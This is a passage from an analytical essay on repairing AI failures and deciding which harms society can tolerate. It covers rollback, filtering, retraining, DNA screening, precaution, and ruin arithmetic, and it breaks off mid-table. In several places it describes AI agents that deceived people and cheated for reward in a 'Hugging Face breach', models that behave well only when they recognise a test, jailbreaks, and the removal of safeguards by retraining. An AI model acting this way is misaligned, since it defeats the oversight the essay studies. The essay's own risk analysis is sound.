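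A developer can roll back a model in a day, but it can't undo past conversations, so the rollback of GPT‑4o did nothing for people who had already acted on its bad advice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company acknowledged that many had started to ask the chatbot for deeply personal advice.

### Choosing a repair

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it had a recent version without the fault. If the earlier version has the same fault, a developer has to filter the model's inputs and outputs or retrain the model.

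| Repair | Speed | Reliability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Reduces the problem but leaves the model as it was | May alter other answers |
| Roll back | About a day for GPT-4o | High, if the earlier version lacked the fault | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Filter requests and answers | Fast if a suitable filter exists | Good against ordinary misuse, weaker against determined attackers | Costs extra computing power and blocks some legitimate requests |
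| Retrain | Usually slowest, since the new version needs testing | Good against known failures, uncertain against new ones | May change unrelated behaviour |

Bengio and colleagues consider filters very effective at reducing accidents and misuse. But a developer that blocks answers about virology to stop bioterrorists also hinders students and scientists who want to fight disease, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

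Retraining changes the model itself. In adversarial training, developers collect inputs that made a model misbehave and train it to handle them properly, so they first need an example of each kind of failure. Unlearning is meant to suppress a whole area of dangerous knowledge. It can make a model much safer, according to Bengio and colleagues, but researchers have struggled to make the effect last, and the model also loses some useful abilities. Retraining introduced the fault in the GPT-4o update, so a developer that retrains a model to remove one fault could introduce another.

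### Do repaired safeguards hold?

Nobody was trying to bring GPT-4o's flattery back, but people keep looking for ways around safeguards against misuse after every repair. Bengio and colleagues describe a recent project that crowdsourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They found in early 2026 that many of the best models resisted most of the well-known techniques, but that attackers could consistently find new ones. The models therefore remained vulnerable even though individual repairs often worked.

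Retraining usually just makes a bad answer less likely. Suppose a repair cuts the chance that an attack works from 5% to 0.1%. An ordinary user will probably never see the failure again. But if the attempts are independent, someone who can try 2,000 times still has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

The company that runs the model can limit those attempts by watching for users who repeatedly ask for dangerous help and closing their accounts, although this may also shut out researchers who are testing the model's safety. The company's repair therefore depends on continuous monitoring as well as on the model. A safeguard's robustness is also hard to measure, so a developer's own successful test is only modest evidence that a repair will withstand a determined attacker.

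### A model that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or trained parameters, anyone can store them on a private computer. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but people who already have the file can keep running it or post it elsewhere. The developer has no access to their computers, so it cannot recall the model or force an update.

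The PHP developers can't force an update either, but most website owners want a patch because the flaw endangers their own sites. An open-weight model that helps people write malicious software mainly endangers people other than its user, and a criminal has no reason to install a version that refuses to help. By contrast, a hospital whose open model gives bad medical summaries will probably want the corrected version, so that kind of fault is a lot like an ordinary software flaw.

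Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes cheaply, and some developers publish models without any. Bernardi and colleagues note that the French company Mistral released some models this way so that users could test and refine their own moderation.

Developers therefore have to do most of the repair work before release. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later. Removing data seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow kinds of behaviour, and may also remove some useful abilities. Developers can also give outside auditors full access, release the model to progressively larger groups, and test what happens when someone deliberately retrains it to do harm. OpenAI ran such a test on its 2025 open models, gpt-oss, and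 reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Other research has found that people can still disable safeguards by retraining a model, so it remains uncertain how strong these protections are.

After release, a developer can publish a corrected version and warn companies that build products on the old one. Hosting sites can refuse to carry versions modified for harmful purposes. Researchers are working on ways to trace a modified model back to the original, which would help investigators but would not stop anyone from using the modified model.

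If a private model's weights are leaked or stolen, its developer cannot fix the copies, and whoever has them could strip out the safeguards. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they thought security at some companies might not stop a sophisticated attacker.

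### Avoid, defend, remedy

If nobody can repair the model, people can still change the world around it. Climate policy likewise includes both cutting emissions and building flood defences. Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps from an AI system to its worst effects: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Many efforts to make advanced AI safer act on the first two steps.

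Bernardi and colleagues want more work on the other three, which they call adaptation, partly because the number of developers keeps growing. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By the time Bernardi and colleagues wrote, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3.

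Their scheme has one kind of measure for each of the last three steps:

- **Avoid** the harmful use, by making it harder or more costly.
- **Defend** against it, so that an attempt is less likely to cause harm.
- **Remedy** the harm that still happens, to limit the damage that follows.

In spear phishing, a criminal sends a deceptive message written for a particular person. For example, a criminal might use a model to write to an accounts clerk at a building firm, pretending to be a supplier with new bank details. To avoid the attack, the firm could stop publishing its staff's contact details, and the police could visibly prosecute this kind of fraud. To defend against it, a mail filter could flag the message, and the firm could require a second employee to approve any change of bank details. If the clerk still pays, the bank might recover some of the money, and insurance could cover some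 of the rest.

These measures multiply one another's effects. If criminals send 10,000 such messages, 0.2% of them succeed and each success costs $50,000, the total loss is $1 million. Halving all three figures cuts the loss to $125,000. But a model also makes messages easy to write. If criminals respond by sending ten times as many, the loss rises to $1.25 million, above the original loss. Insurance moves the loss from the victim to the insurer without changing the total.

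A society therefore has to keep adjusting its defences. Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens.
2. Find possible responses and judge which would work at a reasonable cost.
3. Put the chosen responses in place, measure the results and start again.

In the phishing example, banks and police could first compare reports to learn how the new messages differ from old ones. They could then run a trial of warnings and second approvals, and afterwards check whether losses fell among firms that used them. The cycle can also begin before anyone suffers harm, for example when a developer's tests show that a new model writes unusually persuasive messages.

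*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* leaves open whether its example measures would work well enough, and history suggests that adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, points out that road deaths rose with the number of cars but began to fall around 1970, even though the number of cars kept growing. By then, cars had killed a great many people over most of a century. The essay credits the fall to seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, as well as speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

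### Fraud, biological threats and public trust

How well this approach works depends on the harm. The table's times for fraud and public trust are rough judgements, because nobody seems to have measured them.

| | Fraud | Biological threats | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a fix exist? | Many partial ones | Partial ones, such as DNA screening and vaccines | No reliable one |
| How long does it take? | Days to months for one organisation | About 25 years for DNA screening in the United States | Unknown, probably years |
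| Who must act? | Mail services, banks, employers and police | DNA suppliers, machine makers, governments and health services | Online platforms, news media, election officials and the public |

Fraud is the easiest of the three to reduce, because an organisation can protect itself without waiting for others. The building firm can start requiring a second approval this week, and a large mail service can improve its filter for all its customers at once. The third step of the cycle is harder. Bengio and colleagues found plenty of documented scams that used AI but little systematic data on how common or costly they are. A government therefore can't easily tell whether the country's defences are keeping up, even though each firm can count its own losses.

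Besides information, a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments can make these requirements harder to meet whether or not the attacker uses AI. DNA synthesis screening is the most developed measure of this kind.

### DNA synthesis screening

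Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies or print it themselves on benchtop machines. Suppliers that screen orders check each one for genetic sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If they find such a sequence, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

In 2002 scientists showed they could build a poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace those rules (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

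The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with a system that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
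- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- People who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is stronger than the 2024 rules, which relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves, but it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A future administration could also change it without Congress. Two bills were before Congress in November. One of them, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and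 biological dangers, wants lawmakers to combine the bills into one that covers every supplier.

Some suppliers want this too. Jason Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that screening costs his company money and sometimes loses it a sale, which may go to a competitor that doesn't screen. His company would gain from a rule that bound its competitors, but his argument is sound, because one careless supplier can undo the work of all the others. Life-sciences researchers, national security experts and former White House officials made the same demand in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

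Even a law that covered the whole American market would leave gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects to the policy's exemption for the shortest sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about benchtop machines that laboratories already own, because the policy encourages but does not require makers to buy them back. Gammack adds that most screening systems look for sequences that resemble known threats, and AI may help people design dangerous sequences that don't. NIST will have to test screeners and maintain the list of known threats, and its funding for this work is uncertain.

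Other countries have to act as well. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. This could work faster than a treaty, but only for suppliers that want American customers.

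The funder Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Up to a fifth of suppliers could then still sell without screening, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it unclear which ones might let an order through. Software researchers often publish a flaw so that users can protect themselves, but naming a careless DNA supplier would mostly help people who want to evade screening.

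Screening therefore makes an attack harder but does not fully prevent one. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would limit the damage from an attack that got past screening and would help in a natural pandemic.

### Why trust is harder to repair

Realistic fakes can deceive voters, and they can also let a politician dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Researchers call this second effect the liar's dividend. It grows as people come to believe they cannot tell real recordings from fake ones, so it can do harm even when nobody has made a fake.

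Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to elections. Governments can criminalise interference. Social media platforms can require new users to prove they are human and can label suspected fakes, while cameras and editing programs can record a picture's origin and any later edits. If there is strong evidence of manipulation, officials can hold an open investigation and, in an extreme case, run the election again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

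Each of these measures helps with part of the problem. Detection tools can be unreliable, and people can forge or remove the marks that identify AI-made content. A record of origin is more promising because it lets an honest photographer prove that a picture is real, but it helps only if enough cameras, publishers and platforms support it. If public campaigns teach people that any recording could be fake, people may be more likely to believe a liar who says a real one is fake.

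Even a repeated election can only correct the result. Voters may doubt the second vote for the same reasons they doubted the first, and officials can't return public opinion to what it was before. An impartial investigation can give people good reasons to trust the outcome, but they may still distrust it.

### What makes a target fixable

A target is easier to fix when it has these properties:

- **Someone can find the cause or return to a version that worked.** OpenAI could restore GPT-4o without fully understanding what had gone wrong. Without an earlier version, it would have needed a better diagnosis.
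- **The change removes the problem, including versions of it that nobody has tried yet.** Otherwise an opponent who can keep trying will eventually find another way in.
- **One party can change every copy, or the people who must make the change want to.** Website owners want to install a security patch, whereas a criminal with an open-weight model does not want a safer version.
- **The fix leaves most of the benefits intact.** People will resist or work around a filter that blocks too much honest work.
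- **Someone can measure whether the fix worked.** Without reliable data, a government may keep paying for a defence that has stopped working.

Some of these overlap with the factors Shevlane and Dafoe used to decide whether publishing a flaw helps defenders, particularly whether a solution exists and how easily it spreads.

A target can also lose these properties over time. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Suppose an agency lets a model decide claims for disability benefits. If the model turns out to be unfair in the first year, experienced staff can take over while the agency looks for the cause. After ten years, most of those people will have left. The agency can still switch the model off, but it may be unable to roll back to human decisions unless it has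 kept enough people in practice to make them.

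## Which harms are tolerable while society adjusts

A benefits agency that catches an unfair model early can repay the claimants and try another approach. Other failures take decades to notice, or do so much damage that nobody can try again. Before a society relies on resilient response to govern a technology, it needs some idea of which kind of failure to expect.

### Five conditions

Learning from failure is a reasonable policy when the failures meet these conditions:

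1. Each failure is bounded, so it harms a limited number of people even if the response goes badly.
2. People can see the harm soon after it begins.
3. Investigators can trace it to its cause.
4. Someone can fix the cause faster than the failure recurs.
5. The society can survive the failure, meaning that it can return to its former state or at least try again. Harm that fails this test is irrecoverable.

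Wildavsky asked when planners know enough to prevent a harm. These conditions are for deciding when a society can afford not to.

The first four conditions can partly make up for one another. A failure that takes a year to trace may be acceptable if it affects few people, and a widespread one may be acceptable if a developer can fix it overnight. But nothing makes up for failing to meet the fifth, because quick detection and repair do not help a society that cannot recover from the harm.

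### Thalidomide, asbestos and CFCs

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe malformations, especially of the limbs, in an estimated 10,000 or more babies, many of whom died. The harm appeared within months, and such malformations were so rare that a cluster was easy to notice. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked the malformations to the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November.

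Thalidomide meets most of the conditions, yet hardly anyone would call the outcome acceptable, so the conditions are only a minimum. American families mostly escaped the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Being able to trace a severe harm afterwards does not justify skipping a modest delay that could prevent it. Doctors might also have taken many more years to notice the harm if thalidomide had instead slightly raised the rate of a common birth defect.

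Asbestos fails the second condition. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about the dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in common use until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. If an industry exposes 10,000 new workers a year and the disease takes 30 years to appear, the industry will have exposed 300,000 people by the time the first falls ill, and a ban will come too late for most of them. Mesothelioma was still killing more than 2,000 people a year in Britain in the early 2020s.

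Chemists developed CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, around 1930 as a safer replacement for toxic refrigerants such as ammonia. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of CFCs. The molecules last for decades or longer, so a United Nations assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2040 over most of the world, and around 2066 over Antarctica.

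The damage from CFCs was global and slow, and only part of it is reversible, since no treaty can undo the extra skin cancers. Governments could act quickly after the ozone hole was reported in 1985 partly because chemists had explained in 1974 how CFCs destroy ozone. Without that prediction, governments would first have had to find the cause. The response to CFCs, often called a success for environmental policy, is therefore poor evidence for relying on response alone.

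### How often is precaution mistaken?

The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, included asbestos and ozone-destroying chemicals among its 14 case studies. It drew 12 lessons from the cases and found that people in authority had often ignored clear evidence of a hazard. Critics of precaution reply that governments also act on dangers that turn out not to exist. The volume's editors had asked industry for examples of such false alarms and received none they thought suitable.

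In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. Only four met its definition of a false alarm, which required that a government had acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the risk was not real. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. The rest included scares that had never led to regulation, and rules that reduced one risk but created another.

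The four false alarms were:

- American farm officials encouraged extra planting in 1971 because they expected a maize disease to return and destroy much of the harvest.
- The US government required a cancer warning on saccharin in 1977, after the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not have this effect in people.
- American regulators were slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills dangerous bacteria.
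- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

The flu campaign shows the harm a false alarm can do. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Officials vaccinated about 40 million people before they stopped over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths. The feared epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but others thought distributing it would then take too long.

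The count of four has drawn serious criticism. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner published an earlier version in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Cox welcomed their attempt to count but objected that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. He argued that researchers using such criteria could miss false alarms.

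The Scientific Alliance, a British group hostile to much environmental regulation, attacked the second volume as political in an article for the Cambridge Network. It complained that the count treated the safety of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine as an open question. That complaint is doubtful, because Hansen and Tickner describe the large studies that found no link with autism and class the scare as one that never led to regulation. But their classification is also a problem, because British parents vaccinated fewer children as a result of the scare, which shows that a false alarm can do harm without any regulation.

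Four out of 88 also can't be treated as an error rate, because the 88 cases came from critics' lists, most of them from just a few lists, and nobody counted all the precautionary rules that governments had made. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but the editors had chosen missed warnings for the first volume, so the two collections can't show which is more common. The count is better evidence for the narrower claim that people who call a regulation needless are often wrong about the risk.

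The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argued, more fundamentally, that precaution seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. In the flu campaign, for example, mass vaccination was a precaution against influenza, and holding back would have been a precaution against harm from the vaccine, so officials still had to compare the two risks.

### The arithmetic of ruin

That comparison changes when one of the risks is irrecoverable. Suppose each trial of a technology carries a 1% chance of irrecoverable harm. The chance of surviving n trials is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% after 69 trials and 37% after 100. If the trials continue and the risk never falls, ruin is eventually certain, however large the benefits of each trial.

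Learning can change this result. If each trial that the society survives cuts the risk by a tenth, the risks are 1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on. Added together forever, they come to

0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1,

and the chance of surviving any number of trials is approximately e^(−0.1), or about 90%. A society that learns this fast can keep going indefinitely and faces only about a one-in-ten chance of ruin in total.

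The result is sensitive to how fast people learn and how dangerous the first trial is:

| Risk on the first trial | Change after each survived trial | Chance of surviving 100 trials | Chance of surviving any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | Falls by a tenth | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | Falls by a hundredth | 53% | 37% |
| 5% | Falls by a tenth | 60% | 60% |

Risk can fall by only a hundredth even when people learn well. Suppose each lesson cuts the risk by a tenth, but the next system is more powerful, which raises the risk by a tenth. The risk is then 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of what it was. The society gets the outcome in the third row, even though its engineers learn as fast as those in the second.

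A record without disasters is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk of disaster stays at 1% per trial, more than a third of societies would get through 100 trials without one, and they would see no sign of the risk in their own history.

The 90% figure depends on people learning about the fatal failure from small ones, and often they don't. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The company's personal injury rate had been falling, and investigators later found that managers had taken this as evidence that the plant was safe. But falls and cuts have different causes from an explosion of fuel vapour, so managers can learn to prevent almost all of them without making an explosion less likely.

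Lessons from small AI failures are most useful for preventing the worst ones if both would have the same causes. The Hugging Face breach is fairly encouraging in this respect, because training that rewards cheating could contribute to something much worse, and developers can now look for it. Lessons are much less useful if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, or if a fix trains it to hide the fault. A long series of good results would then be weak evidence of what the model might do when it had a real chance to cause harm.

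Fields such as nuclear safety learned to coordinate their responses by dealing with real incidents over decades. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that this kind of learning could be "undesirable or infeasible" for AI, because incidents could be more severe and there is less time to respond.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that continued invention could lead to ruin even if most inventions are harmless. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because nobody knows how to uninvent something.

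Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing a crime, no world body can reliably stop states from harming everyone, and people have such varied motives that somebody would probably use almost any weapon. He describes four ways in which such a world could be vulnerable:

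- A small group can easily cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by something as simple as baking sand in a microwave oven.
- Powerful states gain a strong incentive to use a devastating weapon first.
- Many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the total is devastating.
- A technology has a hidden danger, and its developers set it off by accident.

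The first vulnerability does not meet the fourth tolerability condition. If one person in a million would use an easy weapon of mass destruction, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 potential attackers, and no government could recover from one attack before the next. The third vulnerability resembles the CFC problem, and uncertainty makes it worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared climate disaster. When they did not know how much money would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

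Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. His possible remedies include very intrusive surveillance and much stronger world government, and he accepts that both could enable tyranny. A permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be irrecoverable, so a government that creates these powers to avoid one kind of ruin risks another every year it keeps them.

The urn metaphor also leaves out how inventions affect one another. Vaccines and better locks change what an attacker can do, so the order in which people develop things matters. This weakens the case for stopping research in general, although a defence doesn't help if the black ball comes before it.

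### Yudkowsky's claim that there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years, believes that sufficiently advanced AI is a black ball. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues roughly as follows:

1. At some level of capability, an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone.
2. Researchers can safely experiment only on systems below that level.
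3. A system above that level differs from the weaker ones in important ways, including its ability to deceive the people who test it.
4. Methods that worked on the weaker systems may therefore fail on the first dangerous one.
5. If they fail, nobody survives to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers will learn a great deal from weaker systems, but he argues that they have to get the first dangerous one right without having practised on anything quite like it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair by hand after launch.

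The comparison also gives some grounds for hope. NASA's Viking 1 landed safely on Mars in 1976, on the agency's first attempt, so the fourth step does not make failure certain. But Viking's engineers could test the parts separately and understood the physics that connected them. Nobody understands the inside of a large AI model nearly as well, so the example supports Yudkowsky's demand for better understanding more than it supports confidence.

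Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument at an earlier point, because they expect systems to earn trust in less important uses first. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

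This is a good answer to the fear of a system that takes orders too literally, because its failures would be easy to see, but it is a weaker answer to the fear of a system that behaves well to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals, that AI also helps people detect deception, and that other safeguards would stand between a model and a catastrophe.

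The Hugging Face breach partly supports both sides. The agents did harm before anyone had trusted them with important work, but investigators could read about the deceptions in the agents' written reasoning. The two sides disagree largely about whether people will still be able to catch deception in much more capable systems. If they can, they will keep learning about large failures from small ones, and the risk may fall as it does in the second row of the table.

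Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using probabilities such as the 1% above. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from many similar crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may even be zero.

They are right that nobody should make policy as if the 1% were a measurement. But doubt about whether a risk exists reduces the danger without removing it. Suppose people think a technology has a one in five chance of carrying a 1% risk of ruin per trial, and otherwise carries none. The chance of surviving 100 trials is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.37, or about 87%, compared with 37% if the risk were certain to exist. Few people would accept the remaining 13% chance of ruin in exchange for an ordinary benefit. The useful response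 to a speculative risk is to learn more about it, and the value of waiting depends on how people learn.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that delaying an irreversible step can be worthwhile even for someone indifferent to risk. Suppose a dam would earn $5 million before anyone knows how valuable the valley is. After that, it is equally likely to earn another $30 million or, if the valley proves precious, to cause a loss of $20 million.

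| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now, with no way to remove the dam | 5 + ½ × 30 − ½ × 20 = $10 million |
| Wait, then build only if the news is good | ½ × 30 = $15 million |
| Build now, and remove the dam at no cost if the news is bad | 5 + ½ × 30 = $20 million |

Waiting is better than building the dam now because it keeps open the choice not to build, and economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its option value. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that ignores this value would favor building, because a $10 million benefit is better than none. If engineers could remove the dam freely, the government should build first and learn later, which is the basic case for resilient response.

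Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may prove disastrous. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. Roughly, a sector should adopt the new technology only when

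gain now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss.

Here μ is the current belief that the technology will prove disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if one is coming, and η is the chance that a sector can't switch back. The lasting loss is how much worse it is to be stuck with the harmful technology than to return to the old one.

Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, people start out believing there is a 20% chance that it will lead to disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, the estimate falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Sectors should adopt in order of how much damage a disaster would do there, starting with the least. If half of the sectors can't switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years.

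A faster-improving technology should spread even more slowly in this example, over almost 60 years. This is because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

The 40-year figure is not a recommendation, since Acemoglu and Lensman chose the numbers for illustration and advise caution in interpreting the results. They also assume that people learn about the danger just because time passes, however few sectors use the technology.

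*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changed that assumption. In its two-period model, people discover a harm only by using AI, and more use makes discovery more likely. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI proves harmful, damage of 3. Suppose also that there is no discounting, so later gains count as much as earlier ones.

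Without any learning, full use is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in three. If people can learn and then stop, it is worthwhile up to a chance of one in two. At that level, an expected gain of 0.5 in the second period offsets an expected loss of 0.5 in the first, because people continue only if AI has proved safe. If they cannot stop, immediate full use is best only when the chance of harm is below one in five. If the chance is 30%, they should begin with somewhat more than half of full use.

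Gans's advice is nearly the opposite of Acemoglu and Lensman's when adoption is reversible, but closer to theirs when it isn't. Developers can find some of AI's dangers in a laboratory, so waiting helps with those, but they found GPT-4o's flattery mainly through use. The case for early adoption is therefore strongest when people can stop the use and only use will reveal the harm. Neither model justifies a trial that could be fatal, since Gans's planner must survive to the second period to use what it learned in the first.

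### Who bears the losses

These models add up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. Suppose an AI tool saves ten million people $20 each, while criminals use it to take $50,000 from each of 1,000 victims. The gains are $200 million and the losses $50 million, for a net gain of $150 million. But the victims lose their savings, while most of the others would hardly notice $20.

Compensation could change this conclusion, because a $5 charge on each user would repay all the victims and still leave every user $15 better off. It works only if someone pays the victims and can tell which losses the tool caused, so it depends on the third condition. Without compensation, the victims bear the losses while the people who gain from the tool learn from its failures.

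Even when the cause of a harm is known, compensation can be slow and incomplete, and it cannot undo injuries or deaths. Grünenthal agreed to a settlement for German thalidomide victims in 1970 but did not apologise until 2012. After the swine flu campaign, the US government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation. That was fairer than leaving the injured to bear the cost of a programme meant to protect everyone.

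Consent helps make a harm tolerable when the person who takes the risk understands it and is the one who may suffer. Someone who tries an experimental writing assistant can accept a few bad letters. The women who took thalidomide agreed to take the pill but did not know it was dangerous. Bystanders usually have not consented at all.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt a risky technology earlier than is best for society if they don't bear the full loss it causes. They may also introduce it to sectors in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation even if the result were disastrous for democracy. A tax equal to the expected damage to others would correct this, but the government would need to estimate the damage in each sector. A simpler rule would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time.

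Restrictions also raise a fairness problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not justify limits on people's freedom with beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This counts against a ban that rests on a disputed forecast of catastrophe. But a developer that goes ahead also relies on a disputed forecast that its system is safe enough, and strangers bear the consequences if that forecast is wrong.

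Consent and compensation do little to make irrecoverable harm tolerable, because the people at risk include everyone who objects and everyone not yet born, and a complete catastrophe would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Fairness matters most in deciding which survivable harms are tolerable, and on what terms.

### Sorting harms from AI

Some AI risks share a name but should be classed separately. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade loss of control by severity and by how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, while "strict" loss of control means human extinction. The Hugging Face breach looks like a deviation, and putting it in the same class as extinction would make both hard to judge.

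Fixing a failure can also cause intolerable harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the worst cases of the first kind, his plan includes shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic side effects. Such a failure can be fixed only in a very narrow sense. He wants societies to prepare essential supplies in advance so that a shutdown would do less harm.

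The table applies the five conditions to particular harms. The placements are rough judgements, and informed people disagree about those marked "contested". For biological weapons, they disagree partly about how much of the danger comes from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk. They also think systemic harms such as the concentration of power are extremely serious, even though they are unlikely to end civilization.

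| Harm | Weakest condition | Tolerable during the adjustment period? |
|---|---|---|
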